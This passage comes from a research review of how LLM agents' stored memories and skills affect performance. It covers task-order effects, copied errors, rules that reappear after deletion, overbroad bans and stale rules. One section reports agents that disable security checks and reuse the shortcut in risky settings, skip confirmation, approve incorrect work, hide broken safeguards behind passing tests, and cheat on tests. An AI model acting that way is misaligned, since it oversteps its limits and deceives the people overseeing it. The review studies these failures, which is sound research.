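Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such lessons by changing the model's input for writing memories. They added the grading rules, the score on each rule, and feedback from the browser, such as an error when the agent tried to type into a box that was no longer on the page. They also rewrote the prompt to rule out programming interfaces, outside websites and requests for human confirmation, and to ask for tips on navigating a site. They did not give the agent the grading rules while it worked on a task.

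In the first shuffled order, each addition helped a little, and all three together raised ReasoningBank's score from 49.8% to 52.7%. In the second, the full set added 1.1 points, and in the default order the score held steady. Ye and colleagues report that the changes closed 31% of the loss from shuffling, but don't say which score they measured the loss from. Their averages give about 44% measured from the no-memory baseline and 33% measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. The improved system still did worse than an agent with no memory in both shuffled orders.

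This comparison is better controlled than the shuffle as evidence about memory. The task order was the same in both conditions, and the websites were presumably handled the same way. Only the stored lessons differed, so the gain of 2.9 points suggests that bad lessons caused at least some of the loss. The rest of the loss remains unexplained, and an agent outside a benchmark would rarely have a list of grading rules to learn from.

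### Five trading episodes in three orders

Lin and colleagues tested order on a much smaller scale in EvoPathBench, their benchmark of agents that learn to trade in simulated markets. They changed only the order of the five learning episodes and kept the episodes themselves, the test episodes, model settings and random seeds the same. They used the original order, its reverse and one other. After the fifth episode, they tested each agent on held-out episodes and compared it with an agent that stored nothing.

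A different system scored highest in each of the three task orders. SkillOpt, which edits a single document of instructions, gained 5.6 points over the baseline in the original order but lost 3.9 in reverse. SkillBoost, which writes several candidate documents and picks the best, lost 0.2 points in the original order and gained 5.9 in reverse. In the third order, a simpler system called Consolidated Memory came first with a gain of 2.4 points.

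Order also changed how often the systems revised their skills. With ten opportunities in each order, SkillOpt saved four, three and two updates across the three orders, and SkillBoost saved four, three and five. Consolidated Memory uses a rule only after two episodes support it. It scored exactly the same in the reversed and third orders, which may mean it ended up with equivalent rules in both.

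Randomness in how the agent applies a finished document probably doesn't explain the differences between orders. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues ran one finished SkillBoost document 50 times on each of two test episodes. The standard deviation of its gain was 0.9 points on one and 0.5 on the other. The differences between orders are far larger, up to 9.5 points for SkillOpt and 6.1 for SkillBoost.

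Randomness in how the agent writes the document might explain the difference between orders. Two runs in the same order could save different skills, and the 50 repeats don't measure that variation because they hold the skills fixed. Lin and colleagues don't report how many times they ran each order. Ten opportunities to update would amount to only two streams of five episodes, and the gains are many times larger than SkillOpt's averages in the main experiment, which were 0.8 points on familiar kinds of episode and −0.3 on altered ones. The result is a good reason to distrust rankings from a single order, but it is a poor estimate of how large order effects usually are.

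### Small effects and small samples

Wu and colleagues found almost no change when they reordered the tasks for their system, which keeps an estimate of each skill's reliability. The system solved 28 of 40 financial tasks in one order and 27 in the other, and overall success across 80 tasks went from 85.0% to 83.8%, a difference of one task. An exact repeat of the first order could easily have produced a difference that small. Wu and colleagues tested only one reordering, so other orders could have larger effects, and they warn that learning from scratch can be sensitive to order when evidence is sparse.

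*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) describes a test in which its system, MemCryst, played 600 games from ALFWorld, the benchmark of household tasks, in four shuffled orders. MemCryst started each order with an empty store and revised its skills after every 30 games. Its success rate ranged from 57.5% to 63.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, compared with 63.2% in the original order. The lowest of these rates still exceeded the 56.2% that ReAct, a standard agent method with no memory of earlier tasks, scored, but ReAct ran only in the original order.

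The formula for variance between orders helps to interpret that spread. If the games were independent and each had a 61% chance of success, luck would produce a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. Subtracting that from the observed variance gives

$$\sigma_{\text{order}}^2 \approx 3.0^2 - 2.0^2 = 5$$

or a standard deviation of about 2.2 points from order. But luck alone would give four runs a spread this wide about one time in twelve. Any early luck that the memory amplified would also add to the variation between runs, and with one run per order there is no way to separate it from the effect of order.

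*EASE* (2026) has the small open model Qwen3-8B carry out the same 120 ALFWorld tasks in six orders, starting each time from an empty library. The larger number of orders helps, but there are fewer tasks. At a success rate near 50%, chance alone could give a single run's score a standard deviation of up to 4.6 percentage points, so only a large order effect would be visible. The paper leaves a fuller study to future work.

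All the ALFWorld and web experiments score the agent while it learns, so a shuffle also changes which tasks the agent meets while its memory is nearly empty. An agent that gains from its memory only on hard tasks will score better if those tasks come late, even if every order leaves it with an identical library. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) avoids this problem. It gives Qwen3-8B a stream of short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark in five shuffled orders, then freezes each final memory and tests it on a separate set of problems. Any difference in those scores must come from the contents of the final memory or from chance. Lin and colleagues' held-out episodes have the same advantage.

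### Difficulty, similarity and order

Shuffling tasks both removes an easy start and separates similar tasks that were next to each other. Guan and colleagues compared the intended order of tasks in their benchmark of five professional fields with 10,000 random orders per field. The share of a task's required skills that had appeared in the task just before it was 5.6 percentage points higher in the intended order. For the ten preceding tasks, the difference was 3.9 points. The calculation uses task labels, not agent runs, so it shows only that a designed order offers more chances to reuse skills.

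Two experiments with agents gave conflicting results on whether such grouping helps. In *LifeMem* (2026), a system that stores experience did better when tasks from the same scenario came together. With GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, it scored 44.1 on the grouped stream and 39.6 on a random one. With the newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it scored 48.0 and 44.3. The paper also tests a simple remedy for the random stream, in which the agent collects a small batch of new experiences from the same kind of task, at most five, before adding them to memory. This recovered 45% of the loss with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with DeepSeek. The order in which experiences enter memory therefore seems to matter separately from the order in which the agent meets the tasks.

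*Speculate with Memory* (2026) found the reverse on ALFWorld. Its system speeds up an agent by predicting what will happen at the next step, and the paper measures the accuracy of those predictions instead of task success. With the system's full memory, 38.0% of predictions were right when similar tasks came together and 42.4% when the tasks were shuffled. The paper suggests that a shuffled stream puts a wider range of examples into the memory early on. The experiment also tested a version without memory in each of three orders, a control that Ye and colleagues left out. That version's accuracy changed only slightly between orders, and the best memory setting beat it in every order on all six benchmarks.

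Starting with easy tasks doesn't seem to be generally necessary either. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) found good results on task streams that went from hard to easy. To find out which feature of WebArena's default order matters, one could run the tasks once from easy to hard with similar ones kept apart, and once with similar tasks grouped but not sorted by difficulty.

The table compares the order tests by design and by the gap between the best and worst order.

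| Study | Tasks and system | Orders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 812 WebArena tasks, ReasoningBank | 3 | 6.5 points |
| Ye and colleagues | 910 VisualWebArena tasks, ReasoningBank | 3 | 0.8 points |
| Lin and colleagues | 5 trading episodes, SkillOpt | 3 | 9.5 points of trading score |
| Wu and colleagues | 80 tasks, Bayesian-Agent | 2 | 1 task |
| *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* | 600 ALFWorld games, MemCryst | 4 shuffles | 6.3 points |
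| *LifeMem* | Grouped and random streams, GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 4.5 points |
| *Speculate with Memory* | ALFWorld, full memory | 3 | 4.4 points of prediction accuracy |

The gaps aren't directly comparable, since the studies use different scores and numbers of runs, and testing more orders tends to widen a gap. Several are no larger than the 2.2 to 6.0 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of agents on software bugs. The drop that Ye and colleagues found on WebArena is the least likely to be due to chance, because they ran each order three times and saw the drop with two memory systems and three models.

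### From an order effect to entrenchment

An agent may score lower in one task order because it adopted a poor method early and kept it, which is entrenchment. The score can also be lower without entrenchment. The agent may have dropped the poor method after 50 tasks, with the earlier failures still counted in its score. Or it may have stored good lessons in both orders but, in the lower-scoring order, met the relevant tasks before it had those lessons.

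Equal scores across task orders don't rule out entrenchment either. If GPT-5-mini always responds to a broken map page with the haversine formula, the formula will eventually enter the memory in every order and stay there. A reordering test would then find little difference, even though the agent never learned to reload the page. Averages for each order can also hide the effects of chance. The formula entered the memory at different times in the three default-order runs, even though the tasks and their sequence were the same, and comparing only the averages would have missed this.

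A researcher could extend the experiment by having two copies of an agent learn from the same tasks in different orders, then work through further tasks in a common order, with regular tests on held-out tasks. If the gap in performance between the copies closed, the second stage would have corrected the effects of the different initial orders. If the gap remained, the researcher could find stored items that only the weaker copy still used, replace them with the stronger copy's versions, and test again. An improvement would show that the weaker copy had failed to find a better strategy that was available.

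## Studies that trace single stored experiences and errors

The score of a bad run doesn't show which stored item caused the problem. Ye and colleagues could follow their distance formula from one map task to the next, but they didn't measure how many tasks the agent failed because of it. Other researchers have compared an agent's solutions with the exact records it retrieved, or changed those records to see whether the solutions changed too.

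### How closely agents follow a retrieved solution

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store each task with its full solution and use the most similar entries as examples for later tasks. Most experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital patients' records. It began with 100 stored solutions and worked through 2,392 questions, with four past solutions in each prompt. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It began with 180 stored solutions and planned 2,000 paths, each with one past plan as an example. A plan succeeded if its average distance from the correct path was under 2.5 metres. CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic from smart devices. It began with 100 stored solutions and classified 1,200 samples, using three examples for each.

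For every task, Xiong and colleagues measured how similar the task was to the ones the agent retrieved, and how similar the new solution was to the old one. With EHRAgent, they compared questions by their embeddings and code with a plagiarism detector. With AgentDriver, they compared paths, written as lists of coordinates $v_1$ and $v_2$, using

$$\exp\left(-\lVert v_1 - v_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

This equals 1 for identical paths and falls off quickly. Two six-point paths that run 0.4 metres apart throughout score only 0.38.

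The more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the new solution resembled the stored one. Xiong and colleagues call this pattern experience-following. It also appeared when either GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 ran AgentDriver.

As in the audit of LEGO-Prover, similarity alone doesn't prove copying. Two questions about patients' ages need nearly the same code, whether or not the agent has seen the first answer. The main graphs also plot two running averages, which can both rise just because the memory is growing. Testing for copying requires changing the stored solutions while keeping the tasks the same.

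Xiong and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 5 to the plans in AgentDriver's starting memory, then ran the first 500 cases. If they added the noise separately to each coordinate, it would have moved a typical point by about 2.8 metres, so most of the stored plans would themselves have failed the 2.5-metre test. AgentDriver's performance dropped rapidly, even in a version that never stored anything new. That version couldn't accumulate errors, so its drop must have come from following the bad plans it started with.

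### Storing everything or only what worked

The next experiment let the memories grow under different admission rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| Admission rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Store everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Store what an LLM approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
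| Store only correct solutions | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and storing only correct solutions was the best rule for all three agents. The differences for CIC-IoT Agent are small enough to be due to chance, but those for the other two are not. The agents in the top row still used their starting examples, so that row isn't a no-memory baseline. The bottom row depends on an answer key, which Xiong and colleagues used as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

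Using an LLM judge to decide which experiences to store helped EHRAgent a great deal but made AgentDriver perform worse than storing nothing. AgentDriver's judge had lenient instructions. A plan could pass if it generally moved towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, so a plan that was several metres off could be stored as a good example.

To measure how much the stored errors hurt AgentDriver's performance, Xiong and colleagues compared each version with an error-free control, which retrieved the same past tasks but saw the correct path for each one instead of the agent's own plan. Every version immediately performed worse than its control. The gap kept widening under the two looser rules. Under the strict rule it narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent outperformed its control, so its own successful plans had become slightly better examples than the correct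 paths.

The widening gap is consistent with errors spreading from plan to plan, but some of the gap would appear even if AgentDriver never copied an error twice. The memory starts with 180 correct plans, and the agent's own plans gradually outnumber them.

### What deletion removes

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether deletion could undo the damage. Their history-based rule removes a record that the agent has retrieved several times if the tasks that used it went badly on average. For EHRAgent with the answer key, this means more than five uses and a success rate of 70% or less. The table shows success rates before and after they added this rule.

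| Judge for storing and deleting | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 38.9 → 42.7 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 63.3 → 67.7 |
| LLM | 31.4 → 32.0 | 37.0 → 34.0 | 60.7 → 53.1 |

Deletion helped slightly or moderately when the judge was reliable, but it did more harm than good when the judge was an LLM, since a judge that wrongly approves bad solutions can also wrongly reject good ones. Removing records that the agent rarely retrieved was safer, and cut EHRAgent's strict memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. Using both rules left 248 records and an accuracy of 42.9%.

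The deleted records matched the current task about as well as the surviving records did, but the agent's solutions resembled them much less, so they were not mainly bad solutions that the agent had copied faithfully. Xiong and colleagues infer that the agent couldn't make good use of these examples and had to rely on its own reasoning.

A poor example that the agent copies well can stay in memory. AgentDriver's rule deletes a plan only if the paths based on it are more than 5 metres off on average, twice the limit for success. A plan that always leads to errors of 4 metres would make the agent fail every time but would not be deleted, which is the kind of entrenchment the system was built to prevent.

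### A false rule that returns after deletion

The agents in these experiments store solutions. When an agent instead stores rules that a model infers from its records, a mistaken rule can persist in another way, which Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call error reproduction.

Suppose a household agent has to heat a potato. The sink is on its way, so it washes the potato first, then heats it and succeeds. A model reads the record and writes the rule "Wash food before heating it." On later tasks the agent retrieves this rule, washes an egg and a tomato before heating them, and succeeds again. The agent stores those records too.

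Now a developer notices that the washing is unnecessary and deletes the rule. When the model next looks for lessons, it reads the records of the egg and the tomato. In both, the agent washed the food, heated it and succeeded. The model never saw the old rule's text, but it infers the same rule again from actions that the old rule had shaped.

A test that checks only whether the task succeeded would miss this mistake, just as Voyager's critic accepts wasteful programs. The extra steps affect the outcome only when a task is already close to its step limit, which was 50 in Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's experiments.

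Unlike the inherited flaws that Shang and colleagues described, error reproduction can happen even if the old skill isn't in the prompt when the model writes the new one. Error reproduction also makes it harder to repair skills by rewriting them from the original task records. Records from runs in which the agent had the faulty rule would have to be excluded, or the model might infer the rule again.

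Wang, Panaganti and Zhou break one round of this cycle into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the model reads at least one record made under a bad rule, $\alpha$ the chance that it then writes a bad rule, and $\eta$ the chance that the rule enters the memory. The chance of all three is

$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

With invented values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance that a bad rule returns is 18% per round. If those values stayed the same and the rounds were independent, the rule would have an 86% chance of returning at least once in ten rounds. The cycle isn't inevitable, because leaving out the affected records brings $q$ to zero, and a perfect filter for new rules brings $\eta$ to zero. $\alpha$ also includes bad rules that the model would have written anyway.

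### The evidence for error reproduction

There is little direct evidence that agents go through this cycle. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou recorded which rules the agent had in its prompt during each task, and so which old rules might have influenced each new one. They flagged a rule as bad if the agent did at least 5 percentage points worse on test tasks where it retrieved the rule than on the others. In most of the six settings, new rules from tasks with a flagged rule in the prompt were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Meta's Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

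A rule needed only three test tasks to qualify for a flag. If an agent succeeds half the time whatever it retrieves, a harmless rule retrieved in exactly three tasks has a 50% chance of being flagged, because it gets a flag if at most one of those tasks succeeds. Rules about hard tasks will also tend to get flags, as will newer rules about the same tasks, even if neither is wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou accept that the association doesn't show inheritance, and say they haven't checked the published rates against the underlying logs.

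They also tested the effect of a wrong rule on the next task. GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of correct and incorrect skills for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model, succeeded on 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. Compared with using no skills, it completed about five more tasks with the correct skills and about one fewer with the incorrect ones. The skills stayed fixed, so this test covers only one pass through the cycle.

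### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores only records of what the agent did and how each task turned out. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either reads them as they are or has a model turn them into a pattern to imitate, a general strategy, or a list of mistakes to avoid. The agent discards this guidance after the task.

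To choose between the four, the agent looks up to ten similar past tasks and scores each option by

$$\hat{r} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the option's average result on those tasks, with a small deduction for extra model calls, $N$ is the number of tasks found, and $n$ is the number of those tasks on which the agent used the option. If $N$ is 10, an option used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used four times gets 0.38. The agent also chooses at random 10% of the time. An option that failed early by bad luck will therefore get another chance, whereas most skill libraries don't give early skills one.

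Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested the design on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (text simulations of school science experiments) with three open models. Each agent completed ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted held-out tasks with its memory frozen. The table gives the average success rate over the nine combinations of benchmark and model.

| What the agent keeps | Average success (%) |
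|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6 |
| Rules only | 49.0 |
| Rules and records | 49.3 |
| Records only | 53.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Agents that kept only rules still beat the agent with no memory in all nine combinations. Keeping rules worked less well than keeping records, and adding rules to the records lowered the score in seven of the nine.

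Anti-Persistence differs from the other designs in several ways, including how it chooses between kinds of guidance, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of discarding rules. A narrower comparison of two versions of the agent, run in four settings, does isolate it. Both versions wrote guidance for the current task, but only one also stored it for later. Storing the guidance lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rate fell from 96.0% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 54.0% to 47.3% on WebShop.

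This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm, but not that the harm came from the agent reproducing errors. A bad rule could hurt simply because the agent retrieved it again, or because it took up prompt space that a useful record would have filled.

Better checking of new skills had mixed results. With GPT-5.5 approving each new skill, the rules-only agent's success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But Anti-Persistence's success fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when Wang, Panaganti and Zhou added the approved skills to it as a permanent layer. They give no measure of variation for either result.

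Discarding rules doesn't remove every trace of an early mistake. In the potato example, the records of washing would remain, and the model could still write temporary advice to wash the food. But it would have to infer that advice afresh each time from whichever records it retrieved, and a few records without the washing could be enough to prevent the inference. The drawback is that correct rules are discarded too, so the agent may have to work out the same rule many times.

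### One failure that becomes a ban

An agent in a sense tests a false rule to do something whenever it follows the rule, but an agent that obeys a false ban never tries the action that would prove the ban wrong.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two bans of this sort. The benchmark has 20 new text games whose rules the player has to discover over several episodes. In one of them, GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems and fuse gems into more valuable ones. The maximum score is 791 points.

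One run used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest, a method that rewrites the agent's prompt after each episode. The agent had tried only one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth episode, its prompt contained an instruction never to fuse gems of the second or third tier. This ruled out combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. The agent scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points. It stopped improving before the ban appeared, so the ban can't have caused the plateau, but it made further improvement less likely.

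A separate run used the same model in OpenCode, a coding agent that can keep its own notes. After a failed fusion, the agent wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete, and repeated a plan worth 426 points.

Li, Qiu and colleagues present these as cases, not rates, so we can't infer from them how often agents make this mistake. The cases also don't show that EvoTest is a bad method. With Opus 5, its average peak score across the benchmark was 66.1 out of 100, compared with 60.9 for an agent that kept complete, unedited histories and 53.4 for one that kept nothing between episodes. With Kimi K3, another model, the agent with complete histories scored slightly higher than EvoTest.

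A similar case comes from agents that choose training data for other models. In *CALIMEM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposes a way of selecting the data, trains a model on the selection, sees its score and tries again. In one run, the agent was already filtering out low-confidence examples. It then rebalanced the data to give rare categories a larger share, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. The agent stored the conclusion that rebalancing doesn't help and never returned to it.

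The trial showed at most that rebalancing did slightly worse in combination with that filter. Each score came from a single training run, so the change of 0.007 could be noise.

CaliMem, the paper's remedy, makes the agent predict each result before it sees the score. In the published illustration, the agent expects rebalancing to add 0.01 but sees a loss of 0.007. Surprised, it looks for a reason and stores the narrower conclusion that rebalancing fails with this filter. Li, Li and colleagues adapted that half of the illustration from a different run, so it explains the idea but isn't a controlled comparison. Prediction can also help only with things the agent still tries, so it may keep a ban from entering the memory but won't by itself lead the agent to question a ban already stored.

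Experiments on CaliMem's parts give a better idea of how much memory helps and harms the agent. On two biological tasks, memory without prediction improved the agent's score by 0.44 and 1.71 points over having neither, even though such a memory can fill up with overbroad conclusions. Prediction without memory changed the score by −0.09 and +0.54 points. Adding prediction to memory raised the score by a further 0.54 and 1.65 points.

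### Shortcuts that outlive their task

A stored procedure can also be correct for the task it came from and dangerous elsewhere. Suppose an agent is setting up a test server and turns off a security check that keeps blocking it. This is harmless because nothing on the test server needs protection, and the agent saves the steps when the task succeeds. Months later, it retrieves them to set up a server that handles payments, where turning off the check is dangerous.

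*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies what its title calls skill misevolution. Agents usually update their skills to make them more useful, and the paper examines whether the saved skills are unsafe on later tasks. Most security research on skills starts with a malicious file supplied by someone else, and other safety benchmarks score a given prompt or file as it is. Neither approach would reveal a danger that appears only when an agent reuses its own work in a new setting.

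*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports failures of this type that began with harmless requests. After a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, the agent also skipped it on later tasks where mistakes were serious. A request to be kind led agents to approve incorrect work. A legitimate repair to a test led them to hide broken safeguards behind passing tests. Some failures arose when the agent wrote the memory, and others when it applied the memory.

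Even the stronger versions of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory than without it on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The paper covers mostly one family of models, and its short scenarios are designed to bring out harmful effects. They show that a harmless memory can cause harm, but give little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

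Memory can also make an agent safer. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes an agent for household tasks that tests and verifies a safety procedure before storing it. With its starting memory, the agent completed 20.0% of 90 test tasks safely, compared with 17.8% without the memory, but its overall success fell from 63.3% to 60.0%. As it practised on 60 other tasks, its results improved steadily. It learned, for example, to wait until the food had cooked before turning off the stove.

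### When copying helps and when it does harm

Agents spread good and bad solutions in the same way, so the outcome depends on how many of the retrieved solutions are good and how well the agent would do otherwise. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability $a$ when it follows a good stored solution, $b$ when it follows a bad one, and $c$ when it does without. If a share $p$ of the solutions it retrieves are good, following them helps when

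$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time without memory benefits from memory when more than one-eighth of what it retrieves is good. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time without memory, the threshold rises to seven-eighths.

This may explain why an LLM judge helped EHRAgent and hurt AgentDriver. With that judge, EHRAgent answered about 750 questions correctly and stored about 1,780 new solutions, so at most 42% of the stored solutions were correct. Its accuracy still nearly doubled, from a low 16.9%. Up to three-quarters of AgentDriver's new plans could have been correct, but it got worse from a higher starting point of 40.5%. EHRAgent also had four examples in each prompt, while AgentDriver had only one, so a single bad example could do less damage in EHRAgent.

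The best results should therefore come when tasks resemble one another, the agent often fails without help, and a reliable test decides what to store. Xiong and colleagues' strict rule met all three conditions with EHRAgent. If the tasks are similar but the test is lenient, errors should spread because the agent will follow bad examples as closely as good ones. Wasteful habits like washing the potato can persist even with a perfect test of success. Overly broad bans are most likely when an agent generalizes from one or two failures and doesn't keep the original evidence.

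Model strength affects both sides of the formula. A weak agent has a lower threshold to meet, but it also tends to store worse rules. In Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's ALFWorld tests, Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 29.3% of tasks with no memory and 26.7% when it stored its guidance. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate rose from 70.4% to 92.7%, although it had much less room to improve.

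## Tests of whether stored rules are revised when conditions change

A rule can be right when an agent stores it and become wrong later. Suppose an update to Minecraft stopped coal from burning in furnaces. Voyager's smelting program would fail at once, and the agent would have a reason to write a new one. If the update only made coal much rarer, the program would still succeed whenever the agent found some, so no failure would prompt the agent to change it.

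To test whether an agent gives up an outdated rule, a researcher has to let it learn the rule, change the conditions, and then check whether later updates to the store improve its behaviour.

### Trading rules that reverse

EvoPathBench, the benchmark Lin and colleagues used to test task order, includes an experiment on whether agents revise stored rules when conditions change. In each episode, the agent trades one asset over 24 steps in a simulated market and makes decisions at three of them. Its score is its return on starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking trading limits or letting its wealth fall too far from a peak. The model stays fixed (Qwen3.8-Max in one set of runs, Kimi-K3 in another), so the agent can improve only by changing what it stores.

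The agent has five learning episodes and can update its memory or skill document after each. Lin and colleagues freeze a copy of that memory or document before the first episode and after every update, which gives six versions, $K_0$ to $K_5$. They test each version on held-out episodes.

In a third of the benchmark's 1,800 task streams, called reversal streams, the first three episodes follow one relation and the last two follow the opposite one. For example, price rises might tend to continue at first and reverse later. The agent sees prices, public estimates of the asset's value and the state of its own account, but not the type of market, so it has to infer the change from what it observes.

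Lin and colleagues then test the agent on a held-out episode that follows the new relation. They use the same episode at $K_3$, before the agent has met the new relation, and again at $K_4$ and $K_5$. Let $G_k$ be the agent's average score with store $K_k$ minus the average score of an agent that stores nothing. The revision gains after one and two updates are

$$\text{REV}_1 = G_4 - G_3 \qquad\qquad \text{REV}_2 = G_5 - G_3$$

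A revision gain is therefore the improvement under the new relation since the change, beyond any improvement in an agent without a store.

Take Single-Evidence Memory, a system that can save a rule after a single episode. At $K_3$ it scored 0.628 points below the agent without a store, and at $K_5$ it scored 0.088 points above. Its revision gain after two updates is

$$0.088 - (-0.628) = 0.716$$

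This was the largest gain of the nine methods, but most of it was recovery from a bad start, and the agent finished barely ahead of one that had learned nothing. The reversal may not have caused the bad start, because Single-Evidence Memory also scored 0.460 points below the baseline on new episodes in streams where the relation never changed.

The table gives the checkpoint scores for six of the methods. SkillX, Trace2Skill and SkillGrad, like SkillOpt and SkillBoost, write and edit skill documents.

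| Method | $G_3$ | $G_4$ | $G_5$ | Revision gain after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.628 | −0.157 | 0.088 | 0.716 |
| SkillGrad | −0.328 | 0.214 | 0.291 | 0.619 |
| SkillOpt | 0.025 | −0.559 | 0.439 | 0.414 |
| SkillBoost | −0.283 | 0.383 | 0.001 | 0.284 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.189 | −0.445 | 0.414 | 0.225 |
| SkillX | 0.005 | −0.055 | 0.191 | 0.187 |

SkillBoost generalised best, beating the baseline by 1.597 points on unseen episodes similar to those it had learned from and by 0.537 points on episodes that differed more. It had the largest revision gain after one update (0.666), but lost more than half of that gain after the second. Single-Evidence Memory did worse than the baseline on both kinds of unseen episode but came first on revision.

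These differences could be due to chance, so they don't establish that agents that learn rules well are bad at giving them up. Nine methods with two gains each make 18 comparisons. If no method revised anything and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. Lin and colleagues therefore applied a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are many tests, and no revision gain remained significant.

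One of the differences fits how the systems work. Single-Evidence Memory can replace a rule as soon as one episode suggests a different strategy for the same conditions. Consolidated Memory usually needs two episodes, so in a reversal stream it can rarely replace a rule before the last update. Consolidated Memory's revision gains were −0.031 and −0.180. Waiting for a second episode protects an agent from replacing a rule because of a fluke, but it also delays replacement after a real change.

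### Why the null result leaves the question open

The lack of significant gains doesn't show that the agents kept their old rules. The data are noisy. In repeated runs of one finished SkillBoost document, the standard deviation on one episode was larger than any revision gain in the table. Lin and colleagues' main table gives averages without intervals, so it isn't clear how large a revision the test could have missed. To show that rules stay fixed, they would need an interval around zero narrow enough to exclude any useful improvement. An average can also hide revision. If half the agents gained a point by replacing a rule and half lost a point by replacing it badly, the average gain would be zero although every agent had changed its rule.

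Some agents may not have learned a correct rule before conditions changed. The full skill documents that Lin and colleagues publish come from a stream without a reversal, in a market where prices have a lasting trend. In that market, SkillX and Trace2Skill both produced skills that recommend selling when the price rises well above the asset's estimated value. That advice suits a market where prices fall back. If agents learned similar rules in the first part of a reversal stream, the reversal could leave those rules no worse or even make them correct.

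The score is also only an indirect measure of what the agent has stored. An agent might drop its old rule and still lose money because it has seen only two episodes of the new market. Another might keep the rule but lose less because it trades less. A researcher would have to compare the stored rules before and after the reversal, as well as the scores, to tell these cases apart.

For the same reasons, the positive averages in the table don't establish that agents revise their rules.

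### Checks that can block a necessary change

Lin and colleagues also tested whether stricter acceptance checks help an agent choose good updates. They compared an open acceptance rule with a safeguarded one in a generic system that proposes new versions of a skill document. The safeguarded rule requires a new version to improve the agent's results on validation tasks and limits how many of those results may get worse. They then tested the proposed versions on unseen episodes to see which choices had been right.

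With the safeguards, the rate of harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. Validation tests agreed with results on unseen episodes about 56% of the time with or without the safeguards, so the agent made fewer bad changes mainly because it made fewer changes overall.

A guard against bad updates can therefore also preserve an outdated rule. For example, before one SkillBoost update in a reversal stream, the agent had met three tasks under the old relation and one under the new. SkillBoost compared several candidate documents on all four tasks. The table gives the change in score for three of the candidates.

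| Candidate | Average over three earlier tasks | New task | Average over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.680 | +3.380 | +0.335 |
| B | −2.936 | +12.141 | +0.833 |
| C | +5.292 | −8.924 | +1.738 |

SkillBoost accepts a candidate only if it does worse on fewer than 25% of the tasks. With four tasks, one worse result is enough for rejection. SkillBoost rejected candidates A and B because each did worse on one earlier task, and C because it did worse on the new one. A fourth candidate changed nothing and also failed.

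Candidate B was by far the best for the new market. But a document that suits the new relation will often do worse on a task from the old one, so this check tends to reject the change needed after a reversal. Testing only on the two most recent tasks would have selected B, but it would also have stopped protecting older skills that were still valid. The agent has no label showing which of its old tasks still represent the market.

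In this case the agent had not yet accepted any skill document, so the check left it with no skill rather than an outdated one. In the controlled comparison, the safeguards raised the average revision gain by 0.422 points after one update and 0.121 after two, perhaps because they also kept out bad replacements. The evidence that checks preserve old rules consists of this one case and the missed improvements, which Lin and colleagues don't report separately for reversal streams.

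### Looking for memories that have gone stale

An agent can also check its old memories for signs that they are out of date. *CRAFT* (2026) tests this with a robot agent that reuses past decisions when a familiar situation returns, and changes the rules without notice during the experiment. When the agent couldn't ask questions, its average score after the change was 0.298, compared with 0.317 for a simpler memory that looks up the most similar past cases. The paper attributes the lower score to trust in memories recorded under the old rule. When the agent could ask questions, the two systems scored almost the same.

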